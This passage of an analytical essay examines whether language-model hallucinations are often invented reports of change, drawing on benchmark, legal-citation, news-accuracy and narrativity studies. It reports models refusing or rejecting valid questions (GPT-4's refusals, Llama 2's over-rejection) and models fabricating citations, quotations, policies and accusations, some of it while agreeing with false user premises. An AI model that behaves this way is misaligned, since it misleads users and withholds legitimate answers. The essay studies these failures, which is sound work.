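A benchmark called FreshQA seems at first to provide the missing division. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, sorted its questions into four groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within about a year, and those with a false premise. They tested models in April 2023 and, in the strict version of the scoring, gave credit only if everything in the answer was accurate and up to date. These are the percentages for GPT-4, first alone and then with search results and a few worked examples:

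| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64 | 94 |
| Slow-changing | 4 | 78 |
| Fast-changing | 12 | 59 |
| False premise | 34 | 71 |

Vu and colleagues attribute many of the failures behind GPT-4's very low scores on changing facts to outdated answers and refusals. GPT-4 declined to answer 60 per cent of the fast-changing questions. Outdated answers miss changes, so the low scores don't mean that GPT-4 invented them. Nobody counted how many of the failures were invented reversals, but the pattern fits the view that a model rarely introduces a change unless the question suggests one.

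Some questions in the false-premise group presuppose a change and others don't. A later version of FreshQA, for example, includes the questions of when the UK adopted the euro and how many home runs the football club Real Madrid has scored. That version also labels each false-premise question by how quickly the answer changes, but the labels don't show whether the premise is about a change. The question of when California seceded from the United States is labelled "never-changing", presumably because the right answer, that it never did, is stable. To find out whether models accept premises about change more readily, someone would have to sort the questions by hand and compare the scores for the two sets.

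Vu and colleagues also instructed the models to check the premise before answering. With search results, this raised GPT-3.5's score on false-premise questions from 36 to 60 per cent but lowered its score on valid questions from 63 to 27 per cent. GPT-4 gained six points on false-premise questions and lost three on valid ones. The instruction led GPT-3.5 to reject valid premises as well as false ones, much as Llama 2 did, while GPT-4 was better at telling them apart.

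### Change stories that nobody asked for

The main objection to this view is that models also write change stories in response to questions that presuppose no change. "Show me that entry is free" presupposes that entry is free, but not that it used to cost money. If a model replies that the museum announced in March that it was dropping its charge, the model added both the old charge and the announcement. The question explains why the model offered evidence of free entry, but not why that evidence described a change.

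Documented examples are scarce. In the study of politicians' opinions, one of the deliberately altered models invented the repeal of a funding ban in reply to a plain question, but a single case from such a model is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. A defender of the view can also look for smaller hints in a question's wording. "Is entry free now?" suggests that entry may not have been free before, and a request for the "latest" evidence invites something recent.

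The best evidence on neutral wording comes from another query, in which Dahl and colleagues asked for a case's later procedural history, "if any", which leaves open whether anything more happened. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 tended to reply that the litigation had ended with the Court's decision, whereas it accepted just over half of the false overrulings. This reply was not always correct, because the Court sends many cases back to lower courts for further proceedings.

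GPT-4's answers about lower-court cases complicate this view. Dahl and colleagues asked each question about a case's later history twice and looked for contradictions, since two contradictory answers can't both be true. GPT-4 contradicted itself on at least 45 per cent of appeals court cases and 48 per cent of district court cases, compared with 8 per cent of Supreme Court cases. It was evidently making up some of the later history of less prominent cases. The study reports only the contradictions, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 invented reversals on appeal, which would be news of change, or decisions to uphold the earlier ruling, which would not. Each rate comes from 100 cases.

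Even if models accepted every false premise, the wording of questions could explain only some of the change stories that users see. Wang and colleagues' sample suggests that about 130 of every 1,000 questions contain a false presupposition, and only some of those are about a change. Suppose that 40 of the 130 are, and that a model accepts half of them, producing 20 change stories. The rest depends on the other 960 questions:

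- If the model fabricates something in 5 per cent of its answers to them, and a tenth of those fabrications are change stories, they add about 5. The question then supplied the change in 20 of 25 cases, or 80 per cent.
- If it fabricates something in 10 per cent, and three-tenths of those are change stories, they add about 29. The question then supplied the change in only 20 of 49 cases, or 41 per cent.

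These numbers are invented, apart from the 13 per cent. They show that how much the question matters depends largely on what models fabricate when nobody has suggested a change, and existing studies leave that out.

### Asking about the same claim in different ways

Researchers can separate the effect of the question from other causes by asking about the same claim in several ways. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, did this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. For each claim, they used five questions or requests that presupposed its truth with increasing force. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the neutral version asked the model to verify the claim, and the strongest demanded a comprehensive report confirming it.

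The table gives the percentage of responses that disagreed with false claims, for three models with reasoning switched on:

| Wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84 | 79 | 79 |
| Mild belief in the claim | 79 | 71 | 69 |
| Request for further evidence | 76 | 67 | 63 |
| Request for a supporting article | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| Demand for a confirming report | 59 | 63 | 30 |

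Because the claims are the same in every row, the decline must come from the wording. Agreement with true claims generally rose as the wording became stronger, so the models were responding to the user's apparent belief whether or not it was correct. But the last two rows also ask for a different kind of text, and a model that writes a one-sided report may be treating the request as a writing exercise rather than accepting its premise.

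Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In about 12 per cent, the model had fabricated evidence outright, almost always in response to the two strongest wordings. Those wordings accounted for half of the sample, so roughly a quarter of the responses to them contained fabricated evidence. The pressure to agree therefore affects whether a model fabricates evidence, as well as whether it corrects the user.

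The wordings Sathyanathan and colleagues describe presuppose that a claim is true, without adding that something has changed. The fabricated evidence in those responses, about 29 in all, would be a good place to look for change stories that the question didn't supply, but they did not sort it by form. Many of the claims are also about fixed facts, such as the position of the Sphinx, where a change story would be of little use. The scoring in other studies of false premises would not help either. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, for instance, the judge model outputs only a 1 if a response challenges the false premise and a 0 if it doesn't.

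An experiment on change stories would need claims about mutable facts, and would need to vary what the question presupposes about change as well as how strongly the user believes the claim. For the museum, the wordings could be:

| Wording | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Does the museum charge for entry? | Neither answer |
| Show me that entry is free. | Entry is free. |
| Show me that entry has always been free. | Entry is free and was never anything else. |
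| When did the museum drop its charge? | There was a charge, and it has ended. |

If the question supplies the change, change stories should be common in answers to the last wording and rare in answers to the other three. If they are also common after "Show me that entry is free", something else must be contributing, such as a habit of news writing or the need to account for the known charge. The third wording is a strict test because it includes "always", so an announcement that the museum has dropped its charge would contradict the claim the user wants to support.

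The results would need two denominators. Suppose that researchers collect 100 answers to each of three wordings and find the following (the numbers are again invented):

| Wording | Fabrications | Change stories | Share of fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the museum charge for entry? | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Show me that entry is free. | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| When did the museum drop its charge? | 40 | 38 | 95% |

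Change stories are ten times as common in the second row as in the first, almost entirely because the model fabricates more; their share of fabrications is nearly the same. Between the second and third rows, the model fabricates equally often, and only the form of the fabrications differs. Pressure to agree would explain the first difference, and the presupposed change would explain the second. A study that reported only the number of change stories per 100 answers could not separate the two effects.

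The experiment should also include museums that really did drop their charge. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by denying that any museum had done so. Llama 2 scored well on the false overrulings in much the same way.

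## The view that most fabrication is not news of change

By those invented figures, change stories are a fifth of the fabrications that follow a neutral question. A sceptic would expect far fewer. Most of the fabrications that anyone has counted are journal articles, court decisions and quotations, which are not reports of change. When models get change wrong, they often miss a real change rather than invent one. People may also remember invented reversals mainly because those are the fabrications worth retelling. If the sceptic is right, there is no pattern to explain, whether by the training text, the known facts or the question.

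### Papers, court cases and people that do not exist

The best-known collection of fabricated evidence comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of legal decisions that deal with hallucinated material in a party's filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. One filing can contain several false items, and Charlotin labels them by type. Pajkovic, in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Work*, a guide from a company that sells legal software, gives the totals for October 2026:

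| Type of item | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A case, statute or other authority that does not exist | 3,583 | 55% |
| A real authority cited for something it does not support | 1,786 | 28% |
| A false quotation | 1,077 | 17% |
| Overturned or repealed law cited as good | 38 | 0.6% |

None of the four types is an invented change. The last one does involve a change, but it was a real change in the law that the filing did not reflect.

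A typical entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about an injury on a flight. The entry lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. When the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. One of the invented decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Like any invented precedent, it would be news of change only if the imaginary court had overturned an earlier rule.

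Some of the 3,583 nonexistent authorities may have reported a reversal, since the label shows only that the authority doesn't exist, not what it supposedly decided. If one in twenty did, there would be about 180 change stories, nearly five times the number of outdated items but still under 3 per cent of everything in the table. A real case falsely cited as having overruled another would also be a change story, and it would be counted among the misrepresented authorities. The totals therefore make a large share of change stories look unlikely, but someone would have to read the filings to rule it out.

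The counts are even larger for academic references. A 2026 audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in four archives and estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated ones in 2025 alone, a figure it calls conservative.

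Researchers who study language models make the same mistake. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked two years of papers from three conferences on language technology and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. About half came from one conference in late 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 such references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Each paper had got past three to five reviewers.

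These references look much alike. In an interview with the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, described them as neatly formatted, with the names of real and well-known researchers, titles that suit the topic of the paper, and believable dates. Like the museum's March announcement, they include a date, but it is the publication date of an imaginary article, not the date when something that had been true stopped being true.

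Outside courts and journals the evidence consists of single incidents, and three of them are useful because nobody had asked for a citation.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts over two months, with names such as Sarah Chen and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site ran a story quoting an executive director who doesn't exist either, Techdirt reported in June 2026. It is reasonable to infer that a language model wrote the articles, but the site never replied, so this is unconfirmed.

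In April 2025 a customer of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, asked why switching laptops kept logging him out. The company's support bot replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription" and called this a security feature, but there was no such rule. freeCodeCamp (2026) reports that the bot gave the same answer to several users, and that a co-founder had to publicly deny that the rule existed.

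The most recent incident involves a strong model, Anthropic's Fable 5, which Sánchez was using in September 2026 to help prepare a paper on how well AI agents find buried evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports that the model copied tables of results correctly but misdescribed what one of the project's scripts was for. It also said the paper had no test of long chains of reasoning, although the paper did include one, and criticised a panel of models without checking which models were in it. Sánchez treats this as one observation and does not estimate a rate from it.

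The rule for change stories sorts all of these the same way:

| Invention | Earlier state in the text | Change story? |
|---|---|---|
| A journal article | None | No |
| A court decision | Only if it reverses an earlier rule | Usually not |
| An expert and a quotation | Only if the quotation reports a change | Usually not |
| Cursor's one-device rule | None | No |
| The purpose of a script | None | No |

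Of these cases, Cursor's supports the sceptic most strongly. The customer had noticed something odd and wanted a reason, and "We introduced a one-device limit last week" would have explained it. The bot wrote a standing rule instead. A customer who had used two machines for a year might well have inferred that the rule was new, but the bot didn't say so. Anyone counting change stories has to code only what the text says. The imaginary EFF director raises the same problem, because readers who know the real one may suppose that the director has been replaced.

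### Why the counts of citations prove less than they seem to

The obvious reply is that the request determines the form of a fabricated citation. A lawyer who asks for precedents gets precedents, real or not, and a model that fills in a reference list writes references. A request such as "Show me that entry is free" lets the model choose between an announcement, a web page, a quotation and a figure. None of the audits covered requests like that. They covered published papers, where a fabrication had to look like a reference to be counted.

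A low share of change stories among fabrications (*f*) also doesn't show whether that share is higher than the share of genuine reports of change among true answers (*t*). In reference lists both must be close to zero, since real references rarely report that something has ended. In legal briefs *f* might be 3 per cent and *t* 1 per cent. The sceptic would then be right that nearly all fabrications report no change, but fabricated authorities would still report change three times as often as real ones.

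The mix of fabrications may also be changing. Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. However, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. Still, software can look up citations, and if developers do eliminate the non-existent ones, other fabrications will make up a larger share of the total. Suppose a model produces 90 static fabrications and 10 change stories, and a citation checker removes 60 of the static ones. Change stories then rise from 10 per cent of the total to 25 per cent, although their number stays the same.

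### Answers that miss a real change

Even when the subject is change, models often err by leaving the change out. The main evidence comes from a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same news questions. Journalists then judged more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

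AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the major accuracy problems included "hallucinated and/or outdated information", so the 20 per cent figure combines the two kinds of error that matter here. RNZ (2025) reports that outdated information was among the most common problems, but gives no separate figure for it.

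Most of the examples are about people in office. When asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died in April. DW, the German international broadcaster, got answers that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took over, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. These stale answers omit a real death or handover, whereas fabricated news of change would invent one.

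One example may count against this view. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* mentions that Gemini misstated changes to a law on disposable vapes. This is fabricated news of change if Gemini made up a change, but an ordinary factual error if it got a detail of a real change wrong. The description is too brief to tell which happened.

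The figures are a year and a half old. The EBU still relied on them in July 2026, when it called for rules on how AI companies handle news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants of late 2026 may do much better on a question like the one about the Pope.

### How a knowledge cutoff produces stale answers

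If a model's training text ends in March 2025, the most recent pages in it that name the current pope name Francis. The model has learned to continue "The Pope is" with his name, and his death the following month doesn't make the model less likely to do so.

A later cutoff helps less than one might think. Suppose that 1,000 pages a month name whoever is pope, and that the training text covers twelve years of Francis and two months of his successor, Leo XIV. Then 144,000 pages name Francis and 2,000 name Leo, or 1.4 per cent. A model can do better than copy this ratio, because it can learn that popes succeed one another and that the later pages count for more. It still has far more practice at the old answer. (The page counts are invented.)

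The model also needs the current date. If the prompt doesn't include it, the model can only estimate it from its training text, and the estimate will tend to fall around the training cutoff or earlier. By that estimate, a user who mentions something from last week is describing the future or making a mistake.

Searching the web often fixes these errors, but it can also turn up an old page. When someone asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gizmodo reports that its source was a BBC article from 2006. A knowledge cutoff can't explain an error of nineteen years, because the training text must have contained plenty of later news. The article described the trial in the present tense, and Copilot repeated this as if it were still true.

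A company's own records can become outdated in the same way. freeCodeCamp describes an unnamed software firm that released a new feature in April 2026 and forgot to add it to the database its support bot searched. When a customer asked how to use the feature, the bot, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, said the feature didn't exist. The customer objected that he was paying for it, and the bot answered, "Honestly? They're ripping you off."

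The story is second-hand, but it bears on the idea that models invent changes to make a claim fit the record. A customer's claim conflicted with the record, and the bot could have reconciled them by saying that the firm must have added the feature recently, which was true. Instead, it kept the old state of affairs and invented a fraud. However, the bot had not been told to support the customer's claim, so the case differs from a request to show that entry is free.

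In law, a stale answer can rely on a precedent that has been overturned. The US Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs* overturned the "undue burden" test, by which courts had judged restrictions on abortion, but a legal research tool later presented the test as settled law. Pajkovic takes the example from Stanford researchers who tested tools that search licensed legal databases. Two of the tools gave incorrect information in more than 17 per cent of cases, and a third did so in more than 34 per cent. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes one of the vendors as advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Searching doesn't solve the problem because the databases still contain a great many old opinions on the relevant subject.

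*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) lists eight ways a legal answer can fail. One of them, "temporality", mixes errors in opposite directions, as Cossio's "temporal disorientation" does. It covers both an answer that relies on an overruled case and one that applies a rule not yet in effect.

### Stale answers and change stories can come from the same model

The stale answers are strong evidence against the pattern if the question is which way models err about change in general. When nobody pushes them, models seem to tend to answer as if things had stayed as they were, and Slocum and colleagues saw the same tendency when they tested a model on events after its cutoff.

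But the question is about fabricated evidence, which excludes stale answers. Suppose a researcher collects 100 false answers, 40 stale and 60 fabricated, and 15 of the fabrications are change stories. Change stories are then 15 per cent of the errors and 25 per cent of the fabrications. Adding more questions that draw stale answers, such as those about popes and chancellors, would lower the first percentage without changing the second.

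The choice of questions matters here as much as it did for false premises. The EBU and the BBC set out to test how assistants handle news, and news questions are usually about something that has just changed. A quiz given a month after a pope's death is bound to catch models with outdated information. The study is good evidence that stale answers to such questions are common, but not that they are more common than invented changes across everything people ask.

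The two errors may have a common source. A model that has firmly learned the museum's £12 charge will give that price when someone asks what entry costs, and it will be wrong if the museum dropped the charge last week. If someone asks the same model to show that entry is free, a story about the museum dropping the charge would explain away the £12. If this account is right, the facts that produce stale answers to a neutral question should be the ones that produce change stories when the model is pressed to support a false claim. An easy test would be to ask a model plainly for prices that changed after its cutoff, and then ask it for evidence that a false price is right.

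### Which errors people hear about

The sceptic also has an argument that doesn't depend on what models mostly write. People form their impression of AI errors from the ones they hear about, and they are more likely to hear about some errors than others. If a chatbot announces the death of a living actor, the actor will probably object and newspapers will cover it, but hardly anyone will notice if it gives page 214 for a passage on page 241.

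Fabricated references can go unnoticed. According to 林's interview with Topaz, the *Lancet* audit found that 98.4 per cent of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time of the check. Topaz started the project because a chatbot had put a false reference in his own commentary. He studies AI, knew about hallucination and had checked every reference, but he missed the false one and a journal editor caught it.

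Reporters also choose which errors to cover. The EBU and BBC study included more than 3,000 answers, and RNZ, Gizmodo, The News International and heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* all mention the one about Pope Francis. That answer is short, funny and about someone everybody knows. It is out of date rather than an invented change, so the press doesn't favour invented changes as such. It favours errors about famous people that readers can immediately see are wrong, and an invented death or resignation fits that description much better than a false page number does.

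Uneven reporting could make most fabrications appear to be news of change even if most are static. Suppose models produce 1,000 fabrications, of which 100 are news of change and 900 are static. If people report one in ten of the change stories and one in a hundred of the static ones, the public hears of 10 change stories and 9 static fabrications. More than half of the known cases are then news of change, although the true share is a tenth.

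The arithmetic is the same as for the thousand policies, and again only a ratio matters. If *r* is how many times likelier people are to report a change story than a static fabrication, and *f* is 10 per cent, the results are:

| *r* | Change stories among reported cases |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 69% |

Nobody seems to have measured *r*, but a factor of ten seems plausible for deaths and repeals compared with page numbers. A dozen reported hallucinations, half of them invented reversals, are therefore very weak evidence about *f*.

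### Selection in the other direction

The top row of the table covers values below 1, which *r* can also take. That possibility is a problem for the sceptic, whose large counts had their own filter.

To enter Charlotin's database, a false citation has to reach a court, be noticed, and be discussed in a decision. Charlotin notes that the database does not track the wider universe of fake citations. Vaquill, another seller of legal software, calls it "a harvest, not a census" and points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. An error is more likely to pass each step if it is easy to prove. A lawyer who searches for a decision and finds nothing can simply report that. Showing that a real decision didn't change the law in the way the other side claims takes more work, because someone has to read the decision and what came before and after it.

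The audits of academic papers have the same slant by design. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* examines citations because a reference either exists or doesn't, so millions can be checked. It describes fabricated citations as the most measurable instance of a problem that probably extends to all knowledge work. Nobody has run a comparable check on the sentences around the references, where a paper might say that a guideline was withdrawn or a drug taken off the market.

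Newspapers and social media pass on striking fabrications, which may exaggerate the share that are news of change. Courts and auditors count the fabrications they can look up, which almost certainly understates that share. The huge totals for non-existent papers and cases come from courts and auditors, so a sceptic can't treat them as a fair sample to set against anecdotes from newspapers and social media.

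Charlotin started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for the courts. He told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

### Invented events as a narrower class

A narrower suspicion remains. Perhaps models seldom fabricate news of change overall, but the events they invent to support claims tend to be reversals. Suppose 700 of 1,000 fabrications are papers, quotations, figures and standing rules, and 300 are events. If 150 of those events are news of change, they make up 15 per cent of all fabrications but half of the invented events. The sceptic would be right that most fabrication is not news of change, but the share among invented events would usually matter more to a user who asks a chatbot what has happened.

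The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it would be empty if every event counted as a change, so the rule for change stories has to apply here too. If the museum opens an exhibition, or its trustees discuss the charge and leave it as it is, that is an event but not a change story. Such events are also easy to invent, so the claim has content only if models invent changes like "dropped its charge" instead.

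Even then, half would be a striking share only if reversals were much less common among genuine events reported in answer to comparable questions. That comparison excludes non-existent papers and one-device rules, and it requires invented and true accounts of events collected without selecting for memorability.

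## Whether invented text contains more change than true text

No published study appears to have compared how often invented and true text describe change, or to have sorted fabrications by narrative form. Researchers have measured how much false replies read like stories, examined the plots of fiction that a model wrote, and catalogued the mistakes that models make with news. None of these studies counted stories about change, but they show where such a comparison is likely to go wrong.

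### Whether false replies read more like stories

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue that people who lack a detail often fill the gap with a consistent story, that language models behave similarly, and that this may be a useful ability as well as a fault. If models do this, hallucinated text should read more like a story than truthful text does. Sui and colleagues tested this on replies from three collections of conversations.

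To score the replies, Sui and colleagues took ELECTRA, a language model used to classify text rather than write it, and trained it further on Reddit posts that experts had sorted into stories and non-stories. The resulting model estimates the probability that a text is a story, and they use that probability as their measure of narrativity. The versions they tried had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, which means they score a randomly chosen story above a randomly chosen non-story 81 to 85% of the time.

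These are the average scores:

| Collection | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | (no such label) | 0.638 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |

The hallucinated replies have the highest average score in every collection, but the groups overlap a great deal because scores vary widely within each group (the standard deviations are between 0.14 and 0.19). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random hallucinated reply outscores a random truthful one about 65 per cent of the time in FaithDial, 64 per cent in BEGIN and only 53 per cent in HaluEval; 50 per cent would mean no difference. In HaluEval, the top quarter of truthful replies starts at a slightly higher score (0.768) than the top quarter of hallucinated ones (0.759).

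The difference is largest in FaithDial, where people wrote all the replies in the table, and smallest in HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated replies. BEGIN mixes human replies with the output of GPT-2 and two other early models. HaluEval's makers instructed ChatGPT to write plausible falsehoods, so these may not resemble what it makes up by accident. None of the three collections consists of spontaneous fabrications by a chatbot, and all of them predate the chatbots of 2026 by several generations.

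Part of FaithDial's difference may also reflect a contrast between chatty replies and guarded ones, because of how the replies were labelled. Its conversations are based on passages of text, and a reply counts as a hallucination if it adds something the passage doesn't support. "I went there with my sister last summer" would count even if it were true, and it reads like a story. Sui and colleagues put every reply without a hallucination label in the truthful group, including replies that the annotators had called "generic" or "uncooperative", which say too little to tell much of a story.

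Sui and colleagues also fitted a regression to 43,842 replies, counting partly hallucinated ones as hallucinated. Narrativity was a statistically significant predictor of hallucination, but not a strong one. By their formula, the chance that a reply is a hallucination rises from 59 per cent at the lowest possible narrativity score to 73 per cent at the highest.

The bigger problem is that narrativity doesn't measure change. A chatbot with no evidence that a museum is free might write, "A friend of mine walked in last summer, and nobody at the desk asked her for a ticket." That is a story, but nothing about the museum changes in it. "Entry charges ended in March" reports a change but is hardly a story.

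Even if stories contain more change than other text, the difference in narrativity between hallucinated and truthful replies is too small to matter much. Suppose 20 per cent of stories report a change, against 5 per cent of other replies. If we treat FaithDial's averages as the share of stories in each group, about 14 per cent of the hallucinated replies would report a change (0.62 × 0.20 + 0.38 × 0.05), and about 13 per cent of the truthful ones. So the study is compatible with *f* being larger than *t*, but gives little reason to expect a large gap.

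In the same paper, replies with higher narrativity also got higher coherence scores, but this gives little support to the view that models write change stories to make a false claim fit the record. The coherence scores, which come from another model, measure how well the parts of a conversation fit together, not how well a reply fits the known facts. Narrativity also accounted for almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means none).

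### Fiction in which little seems to change

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) found that a language model tended to favour stability when it wrote stories without being told what should happen. If language models had a general tendency to write about change, it should have appeared in these stories. In January 2025 they sent gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", 50 times for each of 236 countries and territories. This produced 11,800 stories and almost 20 million words.

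Most of the American stories have the same plot. A woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in a big city and finds it in trouble, perhaps because people are leaving or a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a festival or similar event, the town recovers its spirit, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories she is more likely to meet a guardian spirit in the forest, but she still restores the balance of the village, usually by organising the community. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones are called "The Whispering Pines".

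Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the model's stories favor stability over change and tradition over growth. They base this mainly on a close reading of the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories and on samples from many other countries. They used software to count words across the whole collection, but they did not count changes. They found that the material began to repeat after about ten stories from a country, so the sampling is probably less of a weakness than it sounds.

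They use "stability" to describe a theme, though, and a story with that theme can still contain a change. In one of the American stories, the hero restores an abandoned railway station and gets an old steam train running again. In one of the Palestinian stories, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and a peace agreement later allows them to go home. Both would count as change stories under the rule. The changes in this fiction tend to return things to how they were before, which is why the stories feel as if nothing has happened.

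A news item can do the same. "After a campaign by residents, the museum has dropped its charge and restored the free entry that its founder wanted" is nostalgic, communal and in favour of tradition, but it also reports a change. The finding therefore doesn't show that a model would avoid such an item, only that it might prefer stories about restoring something old to stories about radical change.

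Fiction also serves a different purpose from fabricated evidence. A request for a Norwegian story contains no claim to support, and an invented village can't conflict with a guidebook, so the model has nothing to reconcile. A 1,500-word story needs an ending, and a return to harmony is easy to write, whereas an item of evidence can end once it has reported the change.

Safety training may be another difference. Rettberg and Wigers think it likely that OpenAI's filtering and later training steered the model away from violence and political conflict, which cause a good deal of change in human fiction. War and soldiers do appear in the Palestinian stories, but direct confrontation is rare and the villagers respond with murals, vigils and olive trees. An invented announcement about a museum's prices involves neither violence nor political conflict, so those restrictions would not affect it.

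Genre is the most likely reason for the difference. The American plot closely resembles the plots of television films by Hallmark, an American company known for gentle romances, but lacks the romance. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, 40 per cent of which had a heroine returning to the small town where she grew up. If gpt-4o-mini was imitating that kind of fiction, the stories fit the idea that a model defaults to whatever is typical of the genre. The same model might then write about stability in a story and about change in a news item.

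Rettberg and Wigers also offer the more general explanation that language models learn which things go together rather than what causes what, and that they handle time badly. If so, we would expect models to underplay change in every genre, including news. Rettberg and Wigers reasonably leave open whether the uniform plots come from the model or from their prompt. When they left the word "potential" out of the prompt, the model usually wrote the stories in each country's language instead of English.

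### What models add to the news

A habit of reporting change should be easiest to see in news, and researchers were studying models' mistakes with news before ChatGPT. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) tested models trained to summarise on XSum, a collection of BBC articles. XSum's creators had removed each article's opening sentence, in which the journalist sums up the story, and used it as the correct summary. They gave the models only the rest of the article.

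The opening sentence often contains details that the article doesn't repeat, such as someone's first name. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in about three-quarters of these sentences, which journalists had written. Training a model on them rewards it for adding details that aren't in the article. It can't look up the real ones, so it adds likely ones. More than 70 per cent of the models' summaries contained unsupported or contradictory material, and most of the added material was false.

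One of the examples involves a change. The article was about the Conservative Party choosing Zac Goldsmith as its candidate for mayor of London. One model wrote that a UKIP leader called "Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, mixing up two politicians and turning a nomination into an election win.

These models were weak by present standards, and Maynez and colleagues classified the errors by their relation to the article, not by whether they reported a change. But the models' training suggests a possible reason why invented details might report change. The opening sentence of a news story usually gives the latest development, so a model trained on XSum learned to invent details in the kind of sentence most likely to report a change. This explanation is more specific than one based on the amount of news in the training text, and nobody seems to have investigated it.

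By 2025 the typical mistakes looked different. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM a task that a reporter might give them. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about testimony and data in particular court cases. Each tool answered every question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. This gave 40 responses.

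Twelve of the 40 responses, or 30 per cent, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers. A response with one hallucination usually had others, and the averages that Hagar and colleagues report imply about 36 hallucinations in total.

Most of these were overstated interpretations rather than invented events. The tools described a document as "written for a general audience" without any basis in the text, or presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as a fact about TikTok. Hagar and colleagues labeled the errors using Rawte and colleagues' scheme, and almost all of them fell under "miscellaneous". Several were fabricated quotations and one was a wrongly expanded acronym.

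They rated five of the errors as alarming and describe one of them. ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American lawmakers' answer to Chinese policy, although the document it cited contained no such claim. The invented part was the lawmakers' motive. The sentence reported no change, since the ban was still only a possibility.

This is good evidence for the sceptic's view. The documents covered a long legal and political fight, so they offered plenty of material for inventing a ruling or a change of policy, but nearly all the reported errors are of other kinds. The study is small, though, and one researcher did all the labelling. Hagar and colleagues treat the results as a guide to the types of error rather than a measurement of how common they are.

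The task was also unlikely to lead the tools to invent an event, because it supplied the documents and did not ask for a defense of a false claim. A closer parallel to the museum example would be to give a chatbot a set of price lists and ask it to use them to show that entry is free.

One of the habits that Hagar and colleagues describe could produce change stories anyway. If a trustee says in an interview that the museum ought to drop its charge, a model that leaves out that this was the trustee's opinion may write that the museum is dropping its charge. The model has then reported a change that somebody wanted as one that happened, rather than making up an event from nothing.

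### False alerts on iPhones

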